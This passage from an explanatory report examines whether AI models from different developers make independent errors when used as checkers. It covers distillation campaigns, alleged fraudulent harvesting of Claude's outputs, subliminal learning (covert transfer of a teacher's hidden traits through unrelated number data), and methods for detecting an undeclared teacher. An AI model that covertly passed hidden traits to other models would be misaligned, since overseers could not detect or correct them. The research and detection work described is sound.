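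*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this convergence was a statistical artefact. Larger models have longer representations, which raise some similarity scores by chance. They also have more layers, which can raise the score because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To estimate the score expected by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that one model's pictures no longer matched the other's captions.

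They applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, a common measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. A measure of local similarity kept its correlation of about 0.85. This measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models' representations. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours (10/1,023).

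More capable models thus agree more about which things are alike, but no more about how far apart things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and overall measures also compare different properties, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. Local agreement could lead to shared mistakes if, for example, two models placed bixonimania among real eyelid conditions. But Gröger and colleagues did not study mistakes, and the language models they tested were several years old.

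### Similar style is weaker evidence

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They gave 100 such requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers was 71–82%, depending on the pair. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear because developers keep training details secret, but they suggest shared data pipelines or training on AI-generated text as possible causes.

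Models' answers are similar partly because they respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared their results with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

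Fifteen newer models also tended to give the same answer when Schaeffer and colleagues asked them for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did. It found that models' creative answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

Shared factual errors are much better evidence than shared style that a second checker will miss what the first one missed. Calling time a river is a matter of style, and two models that both do it can still catch different factual errors. Style is also easier to change. Schaeffer and colleagues made the answers more varied just by changing the prompt, but when Rao and Callison-Burch told language models to pay attention to negation and to the scope of each criterion, the models still repeated nearly all of Jev's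 confident errors.

### Some wrong answers are more tempting

Unrelated models might also make the same mistake because it is an easy one to make. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. They can make this mistake without having learned it from the same source.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers. Across the questions, its actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others. These cases could be due to a tempting option,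 a shared false source or an error in the answer key.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested how much of the error shared by Claude and Gemini models could come from one easy mistake. The models estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome when the other factors stay the same, using data on subjects such as diabetes and breast cancer. The mistake is to give the overall association, which includes the influence of related factors. Across 34 estimates, Claude Opus 4.7's errors had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models. Removing the part of the errors that matched this mistake lowered the correlations on real data, but they persisted in a test with randomised data. The mistake therefore seems to explain only some of the shared error.

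Kuai and colleagues likewise found more matching errors than the popularity of each wrong option would predict. It can also be hard to tell whether models chose a wrong option because it looks plausible or because they had similar training, since an option may look plausible to them because similar text was common in their training data. Human experts' answers could help here too, because a wrong answer that only the models choose is more likely to come from their training.

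### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies can show what fraction of shared errors comes from each cause. Leading developers tend to use web text, human raters, popular benchmarks and transformers, so comparing their finished models cannot isolate the effect of any one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping data, similar tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as reasons for correlated forecasting errors, but does not test them. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot distinguish shared training from other explanations, such as a shared tendency to give few top marks.

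Researchers could separate the causes with *controlled pretraining experiments*, which *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes as training models from scratch while changing a chosen factor. They would train some pairs of models that differ in one respect and others that differ only in the random choices made during training, then compare the joint errors of the two kinds of pairs.

| Suspected cause | What should differ between the two models |
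|---|---|
| The same pages | The pages, chosen at random from the same sources |
| The same mistake in different sources | Whether the training text contains the mistake |
| Common raters or suppliers | The people who rate answers and their instructions |
| Common benchmarks | The tests used to choose the final version |
| Similar architecture | The design, such as a transformer and a Mamba model |

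Researchers would study capability by training several such pairs to different levels of accuracy. They would keep accuracy as equal as possible in the other comparisons, because error rates affect how often two models fail together.

The causes may also interact. For example, careful raters might remove a falsehood that a model learned from the web, so changing one factor at a time could give a misleading result. Testing every combination of two options for each of the five factors would take 32 (2⁵) kinds of model, or 96 training runs if each kind were trained three times. *Train Once, Answer All* proposes cutting the cost by combining many experiments in one training run and checking beforehand whether they interfere with each other. This could work for planted falsehoods, but a single run cannot compare two architectures. Most researchers could afford the full set only with small models,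 whose mistakes may have different causes from those of leading models.

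## Do open-weight models add independence when many learn from other models?

A regulator that relies on Claude could download an open-weight model from another developer and run it as a second checker. Whether this adds an independent check depends on how that developer trained the model. Many developers train on text that other developers' models wrote, so the second checker may have learned some of its mistakes from Claude.

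### What an institution gains from open weights

A downloaded model stays the same, so a journal that also saves its prompts, software and settings can rerun old checks. If the journal runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send unpublished manuscripts to another company, and the check still works if the developer goes bankrupt. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so a small newsroom would probably rent access from a hosting company and have to trust that company to run the model it advertises.

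Developers' own services require the same trust. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic makes a similar allegation about DeepSeek. If the allegation about Moonshot is right, a newsroom that used Moonshot's service to check Claude may have been comparing Claude with itself. A newsroom can rule out this kind of substitution by running the downloaded weights itself.

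Open weights also let researchers read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, which can contain information that its final answer leaves out. The institution can also retrain the model, for example to correct a mistake or make it stricter. But a retrained model still starts with most of the original's mistakes, so institutions that all adapt one popular model will share them.

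### Open weights and open data

Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which web pages or other models' answers shaped them. Tracing a mistake to its source requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep secret.

Two projects publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, its code and the means to rebuild its training data. If OLMo labels a false claim as true, a researcher can search its training text for that claim, which nobody outside Moonshot can do for Kimi.

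The drawback is that OLMo and Apertus were both well behind the best closed models of 2025 in capability. Their developers compared them mainly with other open models. The largest OLMo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion, compared with about 1.1 trillion for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released in December 2026.

Published data can also show that a model learned from others. The post-training data for OLMo 2 include text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the data for OLMo 3 include answers from Alibaba's Qwen models. Other developers' models have therefore influenced OLMo, but anyone can look up which ones.

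### How far open-weight models trail

The strongest open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

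Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open-weight models to the public tests, deliberately or not. A newsroom's new claims resemble a private test because no developer has trained on them, so the eight-to-ten-month estimate may be the better guide for checking.

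If a developer caught up by training its model on a leading model's answers, that training may also have made the two models' errors more alike.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the developer starts with a set of prompts, such as programming tasks or users' questions. It sends them to a strong model, the *teacher*, and saves the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. It may then discard answers that fail a test. Finally, it trains its own model, the *student*, to predict the saved text one token at a time. For an answer of n tokens, training reduces the average loss

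L = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ],

where pᵢ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's i-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the student gives a token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum in natural logarithms. At 90% it adds only 0.1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true, so the student learns a false answer in the same way as a correct one.

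A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on those instead of on the teacher's text. The student then also learns which other words the teacher gave a high probability, including wrong ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that this method passed on preferences more consistently, and with less training, than copying the teacher's text did.

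Developers can also use one model to grade the data that another is trained on. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used Claude to judge outputs and to score and filter training data. This is especially relevant to checking because if Claude wrongly approves a false answer, the answer stays in the data, and a model trained on that data may learn to accept the answer too.

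The prompts and the filter determine which of the teacher's errors the student learns. Automatic tests can remove many wrong answers in mathematics and programming, but no automatic test can check whether a claim about a rare disease is true. The student does not directly learn the teacher's errors on subjects that no prompt covers.

Even partial copying can make the student a much worse checker of its teacher. Suppose the teacher accepts 5% of false claims, and the student copies 40% of those errors and accepts a random 5% of the remaining false claims. The student then catches 57% of the teacher's errors (0.6 × 0.95), compared with 95% if it had copied none.

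### Accusations and replies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model that September, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. A model can therefore pick up another model's mistakes from the web, even if its developer never prompts the other model.

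More accusations followed in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

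Anthropic's September report gave figures for five developers. The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Training on Claude's reasoning |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Training on Claude's reasoning |
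| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaning reasoning text, grading outputs, filtering data |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Producing new training data from its own users' conversations |

Anthropic also alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from data vendors, and that Zhipu collected answers from another American developer's top model and used Claude to grade them. A model trained on those graded answers could share errors with both American models, so adding it to a panel that already contained them would add less independence than the presence of a third developer suggests.

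The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows how hard it is to settle such claims from outside. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some credited Moonshot's technical innovations. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

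China's Ministry of Commerce has replied more fully than the companies. In a statement summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. In September it called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

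Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much text a developer finally trained on, or how many mistakes the student model copied. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, so the students might have copied fewer errors about facts than about methods. Whether the teacher's owner gave permission makes no difference to an institution choosing a checker, because a student that learned from Claude under a licence would share just as many of its mistakes.

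### Traces of a teacher in its student

Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), cited by Kuai and colleagues, found identifiable traces of the teacher model in student models' outputs. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports similar traces of DeepSeek-R1 in public models that had learned from it and that other groups had then trained further. The traces persisted even in a family of diffusion language models, which, unlike most models, do not write text strictly from left to right.

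A recognisable style does not prove that the student shares the teacher's errors. The evidence of a problem is more direct when the teacher judges the student. Kuai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that AI judges can favour related models, including students that inherited their behaviour. Li and colleagues (2026) call this *preference leakage*. Using a checker from a different developer is supposed to avoid self-preference, but if Qwen 3.7 learned from Claude, Claude may still judge Qwen's drafts too leniently.

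Kuai and colleagues found fewer shared-error links between open-weight and closed models than among closed models, but they did not identify the cause. Several of the open-weight models they studied, such as Qwen1.5-110B, came out long before the campaigns that Anthropic describes, so the result may not hold for open-weight models of late 2026.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may pick up the teacher's attitude to a subject even if every mention of that subject is removed from the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a strong preference for one animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student on the numbers. The student acquired the same preference, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

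Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that the effect depends on the models' starting weights. They found no transfer between models that began training with different random weights, and their mathematical explanation assumed that teacher and student started from the same ones. If the effect worked equally well between any two models, a developer could not prevent it by filtering the text.

Tang and colleagues tested this assumption with small open models whose starting weights and training data are public. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by an unbiased teacher, and counted the runs in which the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control did.

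| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker without one. There were exceptions, including one student with different starting weights and data order that gained 61 points.

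Part of the signal was how often the biased teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. Students trained on these still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters. Neither result shows what would happen in a model thousands of times larger, or whether mistaken beliefs about facts would pass between models as a preference for an animal can.

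When a model learns from another developer's model and the two were trained separately from scratch, mistakes in the teacher's answers are probably a bigger concern than hidden traits. But two developers' models can have the same starting point. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. If another company trains its own copy of one of those Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek's version, hidden traits could transfer strongly even though the two products carry different companies' names.

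### How to detect a hidden teacher

An obvious test is to see how probable the suspect model finds a candidate teacher's answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found this unreliable, because some teachers simply write text that any model finds easy to predict. They instead measured how much better the suspect predicts each teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model does:

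score = (earlier version's loss) − (suspect's loss).

Suppose the suspect model's loss is 1.2 on teacher A's answers and 0.9 on teacher B's, and its earlier version's losses were 1.6 and 1.0. The suspect improved by 0.4 on A's answers and by only 0.1 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher, even though comparing only the current losses would point to B.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, trained 19 small student models, each on answers from one of three known teachers, and tested whether they could identify each student's teacher from four candidates. They identified the right teacher every time when they compared the student with an earlier version of itself. Without that comparison, the same method never identified the right teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. When they applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the closest match was DeepSeek-R1.

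The method requires an earlier version of the suspect model that had not learned from the teacher. It also assumes that the suspect had at most one teacher, though developers may use several. Rawat and colleagues also say modern models' lineages are so entangled that it is hard to find real cases with known answers for testing the method.

A regulator would also want to know how often the test would lead it to accuse an innocent developer. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimated this by training 100 *shadow models*, stand-ins whose history the tester knows. Fifty learned from the written reasoning of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and 50 learned from reference answers without the teacher. All of them started from Llama-3.2-3B.

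They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. For each question, they calculated how much more likely the suspect's result would be if it came from the distilled group than from the independent group, then added up the logarithms of these ratios. A single question barely separated the two groups, but the weak evidence accumulated, and the total separated them perfectly. For example, if the questions were unrelated and each contributed 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the total over 500 questions would average 100, with a standard deviation of only about 22.

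To turn the total into a p-value, Chen and Du counted the independent shadow models that scored at least as high as the suspect. If there are k of these among M,

p = (k + 1) / (M + 1).

If none of 50 independent shadow models scores as high as the model being tested, p is 1/51, or about 0.02. That is the lowest value the test can produce with 50 shadow models, and reaching 0.001 would take 999. A developer might try to hide the teacher by paraphrasing its reasoning before training on it. Paraphrasing lowered the scores, but the test still flagged the students at a looser threshold of 0.05.

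Chen and Du acknowledge that shadow versions of a leading model could be very expensive. They also assume that the tester knows some of the prompts used for distillation and trains the shadow models in the same way as the suspect. The teacher's owner may have logs of those prompts, but a newsroom does not. The experiment did not include a suspect that had learned from a third model's reasoning. Such a suspect might predict the teacher's reasoning well just because it had learned to write similar reasoning. Institutions will often face this case, since many models have learned from some teacher.

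A positive result would show which model another model learned from, but an institution would still have to measure how many errors the two share.

### Which models have the best claim to independence

The case for independence is strongest for models with public training data, such as OLMo and Apertus, because outsiders can check the data. Independence also depends on the other checker. OLMo 2 learned partly from GPT-4o, so in this respect it is better paired with Claude than with a GPT model. Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models are more capable, but the case for their independence from Claude is weaker, at least until their developers document their training or tests find few shared errors.

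A useful record of origin would cover the whole of training, whether the developer published it voluntarily or under a disclosure rule.

| Entry in the record | What an institution could check with it |
|---|---|
| The model from which training started | Whether two products have a common base |
| Pretraining text, or at least its sources and dates | Whether both models read the same false page |
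| Every model that wrote, rewrote, filtered or graded training examples, with its version and share of the data | Whether one checker taught the other, or both had the same teacher |
| Suppliers of human ratings and their instructions | Whether the same people rewarded both models' answers |
| An earlier version of the model | Whether the method of Rawat and colleagues finds an undeclared teacher |
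| A digital fingerprint of the released weights | Whether a hosting company is running the documented model |

The third entry matters most for open-weight models. A developer's statement that it did not copy a competitor would not replace this entry, because the statement could be true even if a competitor's model had graded the training data or the developer had bought the competitor's answers from a vendor.

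An institution can use these records to choose candidate models, but it still has to test those models. OLMo or Apertus might share few errors with Claude but accept so many false claims that Kimi would catch more of Claude's mistakes.

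## How many errors does a second developer's model expose?

The simplest multi-developer check uses two models and has a person investigate when they disagree. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from different developers accepted the same false claim about as often as pairs from the same developer.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

The 15 models tested were open-weight and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They came from five families, each from a different developer: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo and EleutherAI's GPT-J.

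The claims came from five datasets. Geometry of Truth contains short factual statements, such as which country a city is in. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. RTE and BoolQ test understanding of a passage, and IMDB tests the ability to tell whether a film review is positive. Two of the models did not judge the IMDB claims, which left 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

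The researchers obtained verdicts by asking each model whether a claim was true and recording the probability it gave to the answer "Yes". They also obtained verdicts from *probes*, simple classifiers they trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's activations. A *mass-mean* probe compares a new claim's activations with the averages for known true and known false claims. A *logistic* probe finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. An institution can generally use probes only with open-weight models.

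| | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same family | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Error correlation, different families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, same family | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| False agreement, different families | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Choosing a partner model from another family lowered the error correlation for both types of probe. But false agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points with mass-mean probes and rose by half a point with logistic probes. The choice of individual models mattered much more. On TruthfulQA, for example, false agreement ranged from 1.2% to 24.2% depending on the pair.

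Coverage, the share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes, averaged 0.43 with mass-mean probes and 0.39 with logistic ones. The other probe therefore also accepted about 60 of every 100 false claims that the better probe accepted, and a newsroom that investigated only disagreements would print those 60.

These figures may overstate how well two-model checking works, because the models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that the other wrote. On the other hand, the models answered without first reasoning in words, and none was a leading closed model. Two leading models would probably make fewer errors, but the leaderboard studies suggest that a larger share of those errors would coincide.

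### Why a lower correlation helps so little

In the formula for false agreement, a lower correlation between the two models' errors reduces only the extra overlap from shared mistakes. It doesn't change the chance overlap, p₁p₂, which depends only on the two error rates.

Suppose the newsroom's current checker accepts 20% of false claims. The table compares three possible partners for it, using the correlations the researchers measured with mass-mean probes.

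| Partner | Chance overlap | Extra overlap | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, accepts 20% of false claims, ρ = 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% | 51% |
| Different family, accepts 20%, ρ = 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Different family, accepts 26%, ρ = 0.26 | 5.2% | 4.6% | 9.8% | 51% |

If the new partner is as accurate as the old one, the lower correlation reduces false agreement by 1.6 percentage points. That gain disappears if the new partner accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%.

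When two checkers have the same error rate p, the formula for coverage simplifies to

coverage = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second catches 63% (0.9 × 0.7) of the false claims that the first accepts. If the second instead accepts 30% of false claims, at the same correlation, it catches 29%. A newsroom with a good checker therefore gains little from adding a much weaker one, even if the two come from different developers.

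Differences in accuracy also affected the comparison between families. The study included only one GPT-J model and one OLMo model. Both were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with the other three families. With mass-mean probes, the chance overlap was then nearly the same within families (4.9%) and across them (5.1%), while the extra overlap was 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them. False agreement was about one point lower across families, but this difference was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

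Choosing the least correlated pair of models can let more errors through. On Geometry of Truth, the two models in that pair both accepted the same 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. In both cases the least correlated models were weaker, and their extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of making different ones.

Probes did better than the models' own answers, again because they were more accurate. The initial comparison was unfair to the answers because many models said "Yes" too readily, and pairs of them jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. The researchers therefore raised each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as its probe. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Most of the difference came from chance overlap (9.3% against 5.4%), while the extra overlap was almost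 the same (4.0% against 3.7%).

An institution that downloads a model might therefore get a better checker by using the model's activations, but it should not expect a more independent one. The probes also had an advantage over the models' own answers because they were trained on labelled claims.

### What contradictions can reveal

A newsroom usually cannot measure false agreement on new claims, because it doesn't yet know which of them are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to establish a minimum rate of false agreement, called the *consistency floor*, without labels.

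The method uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false one. Anyone can detect this error without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The consistency floor is the share of pairs for which both models accept both claims.

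Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%, so we can prove six of the ten shared errors from the contradictions.

In the other four cases, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These verdicts are consistent with each other and would be right if the truth of the two claims were reversed, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can detect this kind of error.

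The test would probably miss the bixonimania error for this reason. Two checkers that had both learned the false claim would accept "Bixonimania is a real disease" and reject "Bixonimania is not a real disease". Neither would contradict itself, and the floor would stay at zero.

When the verdicts were the models' own answers, the floor certified 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. The share was this high mainly because models that tend to say "Yes" often accept both a claim and its opposite. Correcting for this tendency lowered the share to 30–78%. When the verdicts came from mass-mean probes trained on both claims in each pair, the share was only 5% on BoolQ. Training a checker to avoid contradictions can therefore hide its shared errors from the test without removing them.

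After the correction, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted on RTE, BoolQ and IMDB were false. The floor on that share was only 2–11%. A high floor is good evidence of a problem, but a low one does not show that two checkers are independent.

The test also requires pairs of statements that contradict each other. "The minister met the unions" and "The minister met the employers" can both be true, so two checkers that correctly accepted both would appear to share an error. The researchers built most of their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but a newsroom would have to write its own.

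### Using a second model's surprise

A second checker can provide more information than a yes or no. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether it can reveal errors through its *surprise* at the first model's answer. One model answers a question. The other then processes the question and the answer, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer given the text before it. For an answer of T tokens, the measure of surprise is

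surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T),

where p₁ to p_T are these probabilities. If the second model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, the surprise is about 1.1. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, a sign that the answer might be wrong (the correct year is 1941).

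The method was evaluated with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUROC of 1 means every wrong answer ranks above every right one.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the second model's surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. Surprise did better for 12 of the 15 pairs. It helped most when the first model was confident in a wrong answer, because that model's uncertainty was then low despite the error. When OLMo-7B answered the questions, its uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.50, while Qwen-7B's surprise had an AUROC of 0.90.

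The advantage was smaller on mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a reference text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). The method failed for one pair on trivia questions with a reference text, where Qwen-7B's surprise at Mistral-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for Mistral-7B's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana explain that surprise stops being useful when both models have similar gaps in their knowledge or are almost equally accurate.

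These results support using a second model more strongly than they support choosing one from a different developer. When Llama-1B answered trivia questions without a reference text, surprise from Llama-3-8B, a model from the same developer, had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for surprise from Qwen-7B. Llama-3-8B was also more accurate than Qwen-7B on this test. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so some of the benefit came from consulting a better model.

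How an institution uses the second model also matters. Among pairs that differed in accuracy by more than five points, asking the second model directly whether an answer was correct gave an AUROC of only 0.52 on MMLU, while measuring its surprise at the answer gave 0.75. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76. This method needed more computing than measuring surprise but was far better on mathematics (0.90 against 0.62). All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be better at direct verdicts. Even so, a newsroom could try asking each model an open question, such as when an event happened, before showing it the date in a draft.

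None of these methods deals well with errors that both models make. In their later study with Shaham, the same two researchers looked for false claims among those that both probes had accepted. They trained a classifier on the models' activations to rank these claims by how likely they were to be false. With mass-mean probes, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on but only 0.64 on new datasets. Adding the second model's activations brought no improvement over using the better model's alone.

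Gorbett and colleagues also found errors with a simpler method, which ranked the jointly accepted claims by how close the less confident probe had come to rejecting them. Among the tenth of claims with the narrowest margins, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A newsroom with time to recheck some of the verdicts on which models agree could therefore start with the least confident ones, though it would still miss errors that both models made confidently.

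### Three lists of software flaws

The case for using models from several developers looks much stronger in software security. The security company Echo had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) search the same three open-source projects for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The models found 121 distinct potential flaws, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

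The article is a press release from Echo, which has an interest in the result. Five weeks earlier, the company had launched Echo Frontier, a product that uses several models to look for flaws (Echo, 2026).

The three models initially reported 446 potential flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach, which left 121. Each model found about 48 of these on average, so pooling the three lists gave about two and a half times as many potential flaws as a typical model found alone.

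Running one model three times might also produce much of this gain. Echo ran each model only once per project, according to *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026). As an illustration, suppose the projects contain 287 potential flaws and each search has a one-in-six chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other searches.

| Number of searches that find the flaw | Expected number of flaws | Echo's count |
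|---|---|---|
| One | 287 × 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)² = 99.7 | 100 |
| Two | 287 × 3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) = 19.9 | 20 |
| Three | 287 × (1/6)³ = 1.3 | 1 |

The close match shows that luck alone could produce the differences, but it does not prove that luck did. The calculation does not depend on who developed the models.

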